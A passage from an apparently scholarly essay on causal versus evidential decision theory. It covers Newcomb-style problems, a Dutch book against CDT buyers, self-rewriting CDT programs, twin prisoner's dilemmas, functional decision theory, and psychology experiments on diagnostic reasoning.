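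Schwarz replies that outcomes an agent can't now bring about are irrelevant to what it should do now. While choosing its boxes, the agent doesn't control its later bet, so it should treat that bet like another person's act. He compares this with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. The pair's worse outcome is no criticism of either player, because neither controls what the other does.

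Schwarz's reply also deals with apparent regret. Suppose an agent has taken one box and thinks it should have taken both, because it could then have bet that the predictor was wrong and won $175 in total. Schwarz points out that if it had taken both, it would still be betting that the predictor was right, and would have ended up with $25.

A remaining difficulty is that CDT's advice depends on whether there is a pause between the agent's two choices, even though nothing relevant seems to change during the pause. The agent learns only which boxes it took, and it still wants the same thing. If it chose its boxes and its bet at the same moment, CDT would treat the four rows of the table as its options and rule out both rows in which it bets that the predictor was right. Schwarz acknowledges this difficulty but accepts it, because an agent that makes both choices at once controls both.

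This position seems consistent, and Ahmed's agent doesn't do badly. Agents that take one box and bet that the predictor was right make $123 on average, while those that take both and bet that she was wrong lose $23. So the agent that keeps the two choices separate may well end up richer than one that tries to avoid dominated plans.

Neal doubts that the game could exist without fantastic technology. Suppose a participant uses CDT to choose a whole plan and settles on betting that the predictor was wrong. As the participant leans towards one box, it becomes more likely that the predictor predicted one box, so taking both looks better, until leaning towards both makes one box look better again. Neal imagines a button that switches the choice back and forth until a hidden timer runs out. The participant keeps pressing it, so the final choice is effectively random, and the predictor can't be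 right more than 75% of the time unless she simulates the participant's thoughts in detail.

If the predictor runs such a simulation, the participant can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulated one. Neal calculates that CDT then favours taking one box and betting that the predictor was right. His doubts about ordinary predictors apply to people who try to choose a whole plan. But someone who reasons one choice at a time, as Schwarz recommends, can settle on a box and stick with it, which an ordinary predictor might forecast quite well.

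### Selling boxes to a CDT agent

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a game in which CDT agents lose money on average. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would *not* buy. Her predictions are 75% accurate, and the buyer knows all this.

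1. If the seller predicted that he would buy the left box, the right one contains $3, and vice versa. If she predicted that he would buy neither, both contain $3. So at least one box always contains money.
2. The buyer's probabilities that the left box is full and that the right box is full must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more.
3. Under CDT, his choice can't affect yesterday's prediction, so buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. He buys it.
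4. Whichever box he buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller foresaw it and left it empty. On average he makes 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25.

An EDT buyer uses the figure in step 4 for either box, so he keeps his dollar. The CDT buyer accepts the same figure once he has paid, because his purchase is then a past act that he can treat as evidence.

In Newcomb's problem, a two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 can say that the million was never available to him. A buyer who loses money here can't say anything similar, because he could have refused to buy. The seller also has a motive to set up the game, and she doesn't need to be very good at predicting. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in a box instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least $0.05, but on average he loses about $0.055. People are often this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors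 program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost, over about 2.2 million rounds.

The buyer might try to defeat the seller by tossing a coin. If she can't predict the toss, he will find $3 half the time. But under CDT, tossing a coin is never better than buying whichever box currently looks more promising, and many CDT agents therefore won't toss one. The seller can also discourage coin tossing by emptying both boxes if she sees him do it.

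Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the game so that the loss is certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't commit on Monday to what he will do on Tuesday, but he knows he will buy a box if the sale goes ahead. He thinks about this purchase as an outside observer would and expects to lose $0.25, so he pays the $0.20. If he had refused both offers, he would have lost nothing. A set of choices that guarantees a loss like this is called a *Dutch book*.

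The loss occurs because CDT doesn't count the act an agent is now choosing as evidence about the past. On Monday, the buyer counts Tuesday's purchase as evidence about Sunday's prediction, but on Tuesday he no longer does, because he is now choosing whether to buy.

A causal theorist may answer that people often have good reasons to see a choice differently at different times. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this for commitments in Newcomb's problem, because an agent loses its influence over the opaque box when the oracle makes her prediction. They also accept it for an EDT agent whose choice stops being evidence about the box's contents once it has seen them. But no such change happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday.

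Schwarz's reply to Ahmed explains why the buyer pays on Monday. On Monday he can't make himself refuse the boxes on Tuesday, so paying $0.20 is the best he can do. But the reply doesn't justify taking a box on Tuesday, when he *can* refuse and it costs him nothing. He knows that he will probably pick the wrong box, and this seems a good enough reason not to play, though a causal theorist could say that one of the boxes contains $3 and that he is right to try for it. The game is therefore a more serious problem for CDT than Newcomb Insurance is.

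By the definitions in Everitt and colleagues' model, a causal agent would avoid the Dutch book but still lose money. It doesn't treat its planned acts as evidence, so on Monday it expects to gain at least $0.50 from Tuesday's sale and refuses to cancel. It then buys a box on Tuesday and loses an average of $0.25, which is worse than the result for the buyer who paid $0.20.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider ways to repair CDT, such as having the agent follow whatever plan it would have committed to before its first choice. It would then refuse to pay on Monday, since planning to refuse both offers is better than planning to pay. But it would still buy a box if Tuesday's sale were its only choice, and its decisions could depend on trivial details. Suppose it decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans it on Friday, and it faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. It would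 take one box, because on Thursday it would have committed to doing so. Without the peppermint decision, its first choice would come after the scan, and it would take both boxes.

Another repair gives the buyer several probability distributions, including one on which the left box is probably empty and one on which the right box is. If he judges each option by the distribution that makes it look worst, he refuses to buy either box. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because taking both is worth $1,000 more than taking one on every distribution. This keeps more of CDT than the other repair, but the buyer has to give up maximizing expected utility with a single distribution.

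### An agent that rewrites itself

A computer program may be able to change its own decision rule instead of signing a contract. The *successor* of a CDT agent, often called "Son-of-CDT", is the agent it would turn itself into if it could. Suppose a CDT program can rewrite itself at 7:00 a.m. and expects to face Newcomb's problem at noon, with a 99% accurate predictor. The table shows how the program compares two instructions to its successor, where p is its credence at 7:00 that the opaque box is already full.

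| When the predictor examines the program | "Take one box" | "Take both boxes" |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00, after the rewrite | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 6:00, before the rewrite | $1,000,000p | $1,000,000p + $1,000 |

The program therefore writes a successor that takes one box if the predictor examined it after 7:00 and both boxes if she examined it before. *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes this pattern and adds that any further agents the successor creates will keep the same cut-off.

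Clock time matters only because it usually shows whether the rewrite could have affected the prediction. Suppose the predictor is near Saturn, more than an hour away at the speed of light, and has a description of the program sent from Earth the day before. At 7:30 she makes her prediction, fills the box and sends it to Earth for a later game. She acts after the rewrite, but no signal from it could have reached her. Under CDT, the program should therefore tell its successor to take both boxes in that game.

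Suppose a predictor on Earth copied the program at 6:00. At 9:00 she runs the copy, watches it rewrite itself just as the original did, and bases her prediction on the result. The code she studies is identical to the successor's, but her prediction would have been the same even if the original had never rewritten itself. The successor therefore takes both boxes. If she had read the successor's own code at 9:00, her prediction would have depended on the original's rewrite, and the successor would have taken one box. The successor wins an average of $990,000 if she reads its own code and $11,000 if she reads the copy.

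### Is this what a CDT agent would become?

People who discuss decision theory online disagree about whether this describes the successor correctly. Some argue that a CDT program should write the successor that will make the most money, and that a program that takes one box in every game would be richer. They would be right if every predictor examined the program after the rewrite. But if a prediction was made at 6:00, before the rewrite, the program holds the contents of the box fixed when it compares possible successors, so taking one box looks like a loss of $1,000.

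Critics add that the 6:00 predictor would have foreseen the rewrite, so a program that was going to become a consistent one-boxer would have found the million. She probably would have foreseen it, but a CDT program can't use this as a reason for the rewrite, because the rewrite doesn't cause her prediction. A program that accepted this kind of reason would have taken one box without rewriting itself.

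A better objection is that standard CDT doesn't specify which rewrites are available. A program that can write any instructions will include an exception for predictions it can't affect. But a program might instead have to choose between keeping CDT and adopting a rule that always takes one box. The one-box rule gains $979,000 in each game where the rewrite can affect the prediction and loses $1,000 in each of the others, so it is the better choice if the rewrite can affect the prediction in more than one game in 980. A program might also leave out the exception if writing it required a lot of resources or was likely to introduce errors. Supporters of the usual description have mostly argued for it informally, and some of them admit that nobody understands the matter well yet.

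They also disagree about whether the pattern is a defect. A causal theorist can say that CDT should lead to exactly this pattern, since the rewrite affects some predictions and not others. Two-boxers such as Schwarz hold that an agent can have good reason to become a one-boxer even if one-boxing is not the rational choice. Newcomb's Revenge supports this view, because a program that expected to meet the demon in that case would have a reason to become a two-boxer.

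Critics object that an agent following CDT would replace the theory as soon as it could, and that the replacement would depend arbitrarily on when the agent made the change. Suppose two programs have the same goals and the same information, but one rewrites itself at 7:00 and the other at 8:00. A predictor examines both at 7:30. The first program takes one box and makes $990,000 on average, while the second takes both and makes $11,000. The time of the rewrite matters to the programs' goals only because it affects the prediction.

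A causal theorist can reasonably accept this difference, since it is no stranger than the difference between signing the contract before the prediction and signing it afterwards. Oesterheld and Conitzer's game is harder to dismiss, because the rewrite protects the program only from sellers whose predictions depend on the rewrite. A seller who kept a copy of the program as it was at 6:00 could use it to predict which box the successor would buy. The successor would treat her prediction as unaffected by the rewrite, and would keep buying boxes at an average loss of $0.25 each.

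## What an agent's own choice tells it about other agents

The seller with an old copy of the program makes money because the copy and the program's successor choose alike. Agents can also choose alike when nobody is predicting anything. Two sisters may respond to a temptation the same way because they grew up together, and two copies of a program will do exactly the same thing given the same inputs. The standard game for studying this is the two-player prisoner's dilemma. The table shows the row player's payoffs.

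| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

The other player faces the same payoffs. Suppose Ruth plays against her sister, and let p be the probability that her sister makes the same choice as Ruth, whichever that is. EDT gives:

- Cooperate: 3p
- Defect: p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p

Cooperating is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. For CDT, let r be Ruth's credence that her sister cooperates:

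- Cooperate: 3r
- Defect: 5r + (1 − r) = 1 + 4r

Defecting is better by 1 + r, so under CDT Ruth defects whatever she believes about her sister.

### When the other player moves

Ruth's sister may have made her move yesterday without telling Ruth. She may move at the same moment as Ruth, or tomorrow without hearing what Ruth did, or tomorrow after hearing it. The table gives the advice when p is 80%.

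| When the sister moves | Can Ruth's act affect her move? | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier, unseen by Ruth | No | Defect | Cooperate |
| At the same time | No | Defect | Cooperate |
| Later, without learning what Ruth did | No | Defect | Cooperate |
| Later, after learning what Ruth did | Yes | Cooperate | Cooperate |

In the last row, the 80% is the chance that Ruth's sister copies the move she hears about. The sister's response is an effect of Ruth's act, so both theories value cooperating at 2.4 and defecting at 1.8. In the third row, the sister's move is still in the future, but CDT holds it fixed, just as it does a move she made yesterday.

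Standard game theory also treats the first three cases alike, because it describes a game by what each player knows when she moves. In these cases neither sister knows the other's move, so the payoff table, called the *normal form*, contains everything that matters. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli point out that the normal form in effect gives each player one decision that depends on no observation (*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, 2023). A sister who hears Ruth's move first can plan one reply to cooperation and another to defection. If she cares only about her own payoff and they play once, she will defect in reply to either. If Ruth follows CDT and foresees this, she will defect too. Influence over the other player therefore makes cooperation possible under CDT but doesn't guarantee it.

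Even when the other player responds to an agent's choice, EDT may also count what that choice indicates about the other player. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance that her sister will copy whichever choice she hears Ruth has made, and a 70% chance that her sister always defects. CDT values cooperating at 0.9 and defecting at 1. If cooperating would also be evidence that copying runs in the family, and so raise the 30% to 40%, EDT values cooperating at 1.2, and Ruth cooperates if she follows EDT.

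Under EDT, the order of moves matters only if it changes the correlation. A player who is told that the other has already moved may start to think that the result is settled, which the other player had no reason to think. If this lowers p from 80% to 65%, cooperating is worth 1.95 and defecting 2.4, so EDT recommends defecting as well. If Ruth learns *which* move her sister made, her own act provides no further evidence about it, so both theories recommend defecting.

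The probability of a match can also differ between the two acts. In Neal's example, which uses the prizes from Newcomb's problem, the other player cooperates with probability 20% if one cooperates and 10% if one defects. EDT recommends cooperating because the chance of $1,000,000 is twice as high if one cooperates, even though a player who cooperates will most likely get nothing. Neal doubts that everyone who accepts EDT would follow this advice in Newcomb's problem itself.

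### Identical programs

The correlation is strongest between exact copies. *Functional Decision Theory* describes twins in separate rooms, with no contact, who know that they reason the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000, and the twin she defects against gets nothing. CDT twins both defect and leave with $1,000 each, while EDT twins both cooperate and leave with $1,000,000 each. It is harder here than in Newcomb's problem to say that somebody set out to reward irrationality, because the only other participant faces the same choice.

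Critics of CDT imagine two copies of a deterministic program in identical simulated rooms, each with a whiteboard. Whatever one copy writes on its board, the other writes too, even if they are offered a fortune to write different things. The critics say that each copy therefore controls what the other does in the sense that matters for choosing, even if they are light-years apart and no signal passes between them. If one copy ran last week with the same inputs, the copy running now would have this kind of control over the past. It couldn't change a past defection into cooperation, but if it cooperates now, the earlier copy will have cooperated too.

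With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these programs can only get 3 each or 1 each. Yet a CDT program that is 99% sure its copy will defect values cooperating at 0.03 and defecting at 1.04. The critics object that the program is certain to get 3 if it cooperates, so it should not expect 0.03.

A causal theorist can accept everything about the whiteboards and still deny that the first program controls what the copy writes. The copy writes what it does because of its own code and inputs, and it would write the same thing if somebody switched the first program off. On this view, the figure of 0.03 measures what cooperating would achieve, given what the copy is probably doing. It is not a forecast of what the program will have after cooperating.

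A causal theorist can also object that if the code guarantees that both programs defect, mutual cooperation is as impossible as a mismatch. An agent that had to ignore every impossible result would then have nothing to choose between. But the program knows that there will be no mismatch, and it doesn't know which matching result its code guarantees. It seems reasonable to deliberate about only the results that one's information leaves open. This makes the case much like Suzie's bet on the past, where CDT counted a prize that she could win only by breaking a law of nature. Under Kment's hybrid rule, both programs should cooperate for the same reason. Ruth and her sister, however, could make different choices, so Ruth's case for cooperating depends on how large p is.

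### One's own act as a sample

Ruth can estimate p by treating her own act as an observation of people like her. Psychologists have long known that people who do something tend to think it is more common than people who don't do it think it is, and many regarded this "false consensus effect" as an error. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, report that Robyn Dawes challenged this view in 1989. He argued that even a sample of one should substantially affect an estimate, so people were right to think their own choices common. Dawes (1999) explains that correlation is symmetric, so if an act is more likely where it is common, a single instance is evidence that it is common, whether the instance is one's own or someone else's.

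Let q be the proportion of a population that would cooperate, and suppose Ruth starts out thinking every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The expected value of q is then 1/2. A randomly chosen member cooperates with probability q, so after one cooperative act the expected value is

∫ q² dq / ∫ q dq = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After one defection it is 1/3. The same figures apply if the act is Ruth's own, provided that she regards herself as a typical member.

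This gives p = 2/3, which is less than 5/7. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an EDT player who knows nothing else about the population defects, because cooperating has an expected payoff of 2 and defecting about 2.33. The same player would cooperate in the game with $1,000,000 at stake, where EDT favours cooperating once p exceeds 50.05%.

Further knowledge of the population weakens the evidence from a single act. Neal describes a player whose starting opinion is roughly equivalent to having seen 2a people choose, half of whom cooperated. The probability of a match is then

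p = (a + 1) / (2a + 1)

The uniform starting point corresponds to a = 1. In the million-dollar game, EDT recommends cooperating as long as a is below 500, that is, as long as the player knows less than she would if she had seen 1,000 people choose. If she knew exactly what proportion of people cooperate, and that they choose independently, she would learn nothing about the next person from her own act.

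People seem to give their own responses more weight than this reasoning allows. Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements about personality, and then to estimate what percentage of adults agreed. For every statement, students who agreed with it gave higher average estimates than those who didn't. Warning students about the bias or showing them the correct figure after each estimate did not significantly reduce it. In another experiment, the bias persisted when people had unanimous responses from 20 randomly chosen others, even though one's own response should matter very little by then. Someone who starts from the uniform distribution and sees 20 people agree should expect about 96% agreement if they also agree, and 91% if they don't.

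### Before and after acting

Under CDT, Ruth uses the same expected rate of cooperation for both acts while she is choosing. That rate is 1/2 if she thinks she is equally likely to do either. Once she has cooperated, she raises it to 2/3, just as she would if she saw a stranger cooperate. It may look arbitrary that she learns from every act except the one she is considering.

The two figures are consistent because 1/2 is the average of 2/3 and 1/3. As in Newcomb's problem, the estimate changes as Ruth makes up her mind, and it is 1/3 once she is certain that she will defect. Under CDT, she must use this estimate even for the act she will not perform, so she values cooperating at 1. Under EDT, cooperating is worth 2.

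Neal defends the causal figure by comparing how groups of players do on average. He imagines two embezzlers, Alice and Sue, who have each arranged for the other to receive $1,000,000. Each can secretly cancel that payment and send herself $1,000 instead. If many such pairs were drawn at random from one population, those who cooperated by leaving the payment in place would end up $1,000 poorer on average than those who defected, because both would face the same proportion of cooperators. Cooperators can do better on average if people play within separate groups, some more cooperative than others.

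Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and that 90% of people in one and 10% in the other cooperate. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the average results are:

| | Cooperators | Defectors |
|---|---|---|
| More cooperative group | 2.70 | 4.60 |
| Less cooperative group | 0.30 | 1.40 |
| Both groups together | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Defectors do better within each group but worse overall, because most of them belong to the less cooperative group. The drug trial described earlier had the same pattern.

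An EDT player cooperates if she doesn't know which group she is in, because her choice matches her opponent's 82% of the time. If she learned her group, she would defect in either case. Her expected payoff is 2.46 without this information and averages 3 with it, so she would pay up to 0.54 to learn her group. A CDT player defects without buying the information and has an expected payoff of 3.

Neal calls it clearly irrational to pay for information like this when one will act the same way whatever it turns out to be. Arif Ahmed has answered a similar objection by arguing that the player faces different problems before and after the news, because her act is evidence of which group she is in only before she hears it. He says that assuming this makes no practical difference begs the question against EDT. Ahmed's reply is consistent, but Neal's objection still seems strong, because the player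 can't move to a better group by cooperating or by paying. In this case, it looks defensible for CDT not to count a pending act as evidence.

Defection looks less defensible for identical programs. Ahmed points out that two players may share a chancy process of deliberation, so their choices would remain correlated even given complete knowledge of their beliefs, desires and inclinations. Alice can learn how that process ends only by deciding. She can't find out her group first and then defect, as the EDT player could, because no earlier fact would remove the correlation.

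The evidence from a single act can seem to matter much more in a large population. Neal discusses Ahmed's suggestion that voting resembles a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Suppose a voter's side has a million supporters, and her opinion about their turnout is equivalent to having observed whether 999 of them vote. If she votes instead of staying home, the turnout rate she expects is higher by 1/1,000, or about 1,000 votes. Under EDT, these votes are a reason to vote, unless her act is equally good evidence of turnout on the other side. Under CDT, only her own vote counts. Neal thinks CDT is right and that people who seem to vote irrationally often have other motives, such as concern for everyone the result affects.

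### Sorting people and simulating them

In an August 2026 paper, Neal argues that the right choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor works. A realistic predictor could sort people into categories and use records of how others in each category chose. Neal describes a town of Norwegians and Italians who differ in religion, diet, reading habits and much else, and a predictor who somehow uses these differences to be right 80% of the time. The participant doesn't know which differences matter, but Neal thinks she would take both boxes if she knew exactly how they linked her choice to the prediction. He concludes that she should also take both boxes without knowing the link, since the same is true of every possible link.

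He compares the prisoner's dilemma to an "impersonal" version of Newcomb's problem, in which the forecast is about a whole population, such as the adults of Toronto. Sue's choice is some evidence of what Alice will choose, but it is equally good evidence of what any other embezzler like Alice would choose.

For a predictor who is almost always right, Neal thinks that sorting is not enough and that she would have to simulate each participant's thoughts, as in his discussion of Newcomb Insurance. He assumes that a good enough simulation would be conscious. Suppose there is one simulation, the participant thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real person, and the simulated participant wants the real one to be rich. Under CDT, taking one box rather than two then gains

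0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

because the simulated participant's choice causes the predictor to fill the box. CDT therefore recommends one box.

If the predictor instead runs three slightly unreliable simulations and follows the majority, Neal finds that the participant does best by taking both boxes at random about once in 6,000 games. This strategy earns eight cents more than always taking one box.

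This argument doesn't make CDT twins cooperate. Each twin may be unsure which twin she is, but she wants money only for herself, and the benefit of her cooperation always goes to the other twin.

### Choosing for every copy

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *timeless decision theory* (2010) is meant to justify cooperating with a twin without treating every correlation as a reason to act. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair 2013) explains it with an example adapted from Yudkowsky. Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers build calculating machines without knowing of one another, and both groups enter 758,439 × 990,452. An observer who hasn't worked out the product thinks its third digit is equally likely to be odd or even. If the Chinese machine then shows an odd third digit, the observer should expect the Mayan machine to show one too.

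A causal graph with no link between the machines leaves out this connection. Adding a common physical cause doesn't fix the problem, because if the observer inspects both machines and finds that they multiply correctly, their known physical states screen off that cause, and their outputs are again independent in the graph. Yudkowsky solves this by adding a *logical node* for the product, with an arrow to each machine's output, to represent the observer's uncertainty about a mathematical fact.

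A timeless agent adds a similar node for the output of its own decision procedure, with arrows to every place that procedure runs. It then intervenes on this node, much as a CDT agent intervenes on its act. If two agents run identical programs, setting the output to "cooperate" makes both cooperate, for a payoff of 3, while setting it to "defect" makes both defect, for a payoff of 1.

Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, an agent also chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best results. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent in effect runs the same procedure, so an FDT agent takes one box. The parasite that makes people fond of cats doesn't run the agent's procedure, so the agent pets the kitten.

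Yudkowsky and Soares support this distinction by considering what a CDT agent would commit to in advance. Before the prediction, the agent would bind itself to take one box. It would not bind itself to avoid smoking if a lesion caused both the desire to smoke and cancer. They conclude that the two cases differ in a way that matters for choice. But CDT already explains the difference, because only the first commitment has a useful effect. The usefulness of committing early gives the agent no reason to take one box after the prediction.

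### The rule behind an act

MacDermott and colleagues describe these theories with *mechanised causal graphs*. In such a graph, each ordinary variable has a second variable, its *mechanism*, which determines how it responds to its direct causes. The mechanism of a decision D is the rule D̃ that the agent follows in making it. If U is utility, the theories calculate:

- EDT: E[U | D = d, what the agent has observed]
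- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), what the agent has observed]
- FDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

Conditioning on D provides information about the rule, and so about anything else that depends on the rule, such as a prediction. Intervening on D cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so the act no longer provides this information. Intervening on D̃ changes the act and whatever else depends on the rule.

For twins with the same source code, changing one twin's rule could mean changing how the code compiles on that twin's machine, which leaves the other twin's rule the same, or changing how it compiles wherever it runs, which changes both rules. MacDermott and colleagues call a model that uses the second meaning *logical-causal*, and FDT uses this kind of model.

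FDT also chooses a rule without considering what the agent has observed, a feature called *updatelessness*. This matters in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, where the predictor puts the million in one box if she expects the agent to take only that box on seeing the money. The table shows how updatelessness and the meaning of an intervention affect the advice.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
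|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, an agent that takes one box when it sees the million makes $990,010 on average, and one that always takes both makes $11,000. Updateless CDT gets the larger amount because it chooses its rule as if the predictor had not yet examined it. But it still defects against a twin, because under the ordinary reading of causation, one twin's rule doesn't affect the other's.

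### Imperfect copies

FDT's advice is easy to work out for exact copies, but real agents are seldom exact copies. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) suggests treating partial similarity as a probability. If two players' decisions are 80% correlated, an FDT player that sets its output to "cooperate" expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.8, and one that sets its output to "defect" expects the other to defect with probability 0.8. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an FDT player therefore cooperates, as an EDT player does.

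But an 80% match can arise in different ways. The other program might be a copy that works correctly 60% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. FDT should count this connection. Or the two programs might share no reasoning but respond to the same hidden influence, as two people with the parasite do. FDT should then ignore the correlation and defect. Most similarity between people probably lies between these cases, and the 80% figure doesn't show how much of the match comes from shared reasoning.

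*Functional Decision Theory* compares an imperfect predictor to a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes, and says that the dependence weakens without disappearing. The comparison works for calculators because everyone knows what they are supposed to calculate. The dependence is less clear when two procedures give the same answer for different reasons. Given 2 and 2, a program that adds its inputs and a program that multiplies them both produce 4. Their agreement doesn't settle whether the second would have produced 5 if the first had. Similarly, two decision procedures may agree about one game and disagree about most others. Whether they count as the same procedure depends on how abstractly one describes them.

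Defenders of FDT can reply that players need to share only the part of their reasoning that handles this choice. People who differ in most other ways can then cooperate, but applying FDT still requires identifying the shared part and saying what would happen if its output changed.

MacDermott and colleagues think that nobody can yet find the probabilities FDT needs, even in principle. To find the probabilities for EDT, one can observe similar agents facing the same decision. To find those for CDT, one can assign acts to such agents at random, as long as a predictor can't foresee the assignments. For FDT, one would have to change the output of a procedure everywhere it runs. No experiment does that, and there is no formal theory of logical causation to use instead. They suggest that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute, because it needs only observed correlations. It may bring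 back the problem of the kitten, which FDT was meant to avoid, but they answer that updateless EDT and FDT seem to differ only in cases, such as the smoking lesion, that some philosophers think are not well defined.

### Agents that predict themselves

An agent could also learn how similar other agents are to it, without first deciding what counts as the same procedure. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*) study agents that predict their own actions as well as what they will observe. A standard learning agent has beliefs about an environment outside itself, but an agent of this kind has beliefs about "universes" that include it, so learning about its own behaviour can change what it expects of others. It can use its past actions as evidence, whereas Ortega and Braun's agent treats its own as interventions.

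If an agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) has learned that another agent usually behaves as it does, it treats its own cooperation as a sign that the other will cooperate. It doesn't need to read the other's code to do this. Two identical EDT agents that have learned that they usually behave alike can therefore cooperate in the twin prisoner's dilemma. The similarity may come from a shared origin, such as the same underlying AI model, or from different systems arriving at the same solution.

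Meulemans and colleagues also consider an idealized agent that starts with a preference for simple explanations. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than one with two unrelated programs of the same length, because the shared program only has to be described once. They prove that such an agent always starts out treating its own behaviour as some information about its environment, which may include other agents. That information may be far too little for cooperation. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, EDT cooperates only if the probability that the other agent makes the same choice is more than 5/7.

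They prove that in multi-agent games, agents of this kind come to play approximately what they call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about its similarity to the others. The proof requires that each agent's set of possible universes include the real one. Even then, an agent may continue to hold false beliefs about an act it never performs. For example, two similar agents that always defect can learn to predict each other's defections perfectly without learning whether they would also cooperate together.

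## How people and language models reason about choices already made

CDT and EDT are rules for choosing well, but each also implies behaviour that experimenters can look for. Someone who follows CDT won't make a sacrifice to do something that is merely a sign of a good outcome. They will also treat another player's unseen move the same way whether that move has already been made or is still to come. Psychologists and economists have tested people on both points since the 1980s, and researchers have recently started giving language models related problems.

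### An arm in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water, before and after physical exercise. Between the two trials, the experimenters told some students that people with healthy hearts can stand the water for longer after exercise, and told others that they can stand it for less time. In the second trial, the students tended to change how long they kept the arm in the water, in the direction that would suggest a healthy heart. Most of them denied having tried to change their times.

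Keeping an arm in cold water does not make the heart healthier, so a student who followed CDT would have ignored the supposed link. The students seem to have acted as EDT recommends, and the case has the same structure as that of the parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. But a careful EDT agent might not have held on longer either. A student who notices that she is holding on to get good news can see that she would have the same motive if her heart were weak. By the tickle defence, holding on is then little or no evidence about her heart. It can reassure only students who overlook their own motive, which may be why so many denied trying to hold on.

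Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, describe this mistake as treating an intervention as an observation. A person decides to hold on, then takes the result as evidence of what their body can do. Sloman and colleagues predicted that people could do this only if the situation was imprecise enough to allow both descriptions. They tested the prediction in four experiments with a dot-tracking task and concluded that self-deception does require vagueness. People can easily be vague about when cold becomes unbearable, but would find it much harder to be vague about whether they had taken one box or two, so the cold-water result may not carry over to Newcomb's problem.

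It is also possible that nobody managed the news. A student who already believes that her heart is healthy, and hears that healthy people endure the pain longer, may expect to endure it longer herself, and expecting to cope with pain can make it easier to bear. The students' denials are equally consistent with this explanation.

Quattrone and Tversky's second experiment avoids that problem because it involved no pain. Students read one of two theories about which voters decide an election. Those whose theory made their own vote a sign of turnout among like-minded people were more likely to say they would vote, although a single vote had the same effect under both theories. Neal rejects this reasoning in Ahmed's voting example. But the election was imaginary, so students could say they would vote without having to do it.

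### Knowing what the other player did

The prisoner's dilemma allows a sharper test because an experimenter can choose whether to tell people what the other player has done. *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992), by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, compares the two conditions. The first row of the table gives the figures usually quoted from the paper, and the other rows give the predictions of three simple accounts of the players.

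| | Other player defected | Other player cooperated | Other player's move unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in the experiment | 3% | 16% | 37% |
| Selfish players who follow CDT | None | None | None |
| Selfish players who follow EDT | None | None | Some, if they think the other player is enough like them |
| Players who return like for like | Low | High | In between |

A norm of fairness could explain why people cooperated more often with someone who had cooperated, but not why 37% cooperated when they weren't told what the other player had done (last column). If people responded only to what they believed the other player had done, that rate would be an average of 3% and 16%, weighted by their beliefs. It would be at most 16%, even if everybody was certain that the other player had cooperated, so at least 21 percentage points need some other explanation.

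On an evidential decision theory (EDT) reading, people who cooperate only when they don't know the other player's move are reasoning consistently, because a player's own choice is evidence about that move only while she doesn't know what it was.

Shafir and Tversky thought people were failing to reason through the possibilities, and described the pattern as a violation of Leonard Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, someone who would prefer an option if they knew an event had happened, and also if they knew it hadn't, should prefer it when they don't know. Shafir and Tversky interpreted Newcomb's problem similarly. The companion paper *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty* suggests why people might break the rule. They may have one good reason for an option if the event happened and a different one if it didn't, and when they don't know which reason applies,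 neither persuades them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player might defect against a defector to protect herself and against a cooperator to take the larger prize. If she doesn't know which she faces, she may instead notice that both players would do well by cooperating.

The percentages in the table fit either account. The sure-thing principle can't show which is right by itself, because one-boxers accept it only when the choice is not evidence about the event. But the two accounts make different predictions. If people reason evidentially, they should cooperate less with someone they regard as unlike them, even when they know nothing about that person's move. If they merely fail to think through the cases, they should cooperate less when someone walks them through both.

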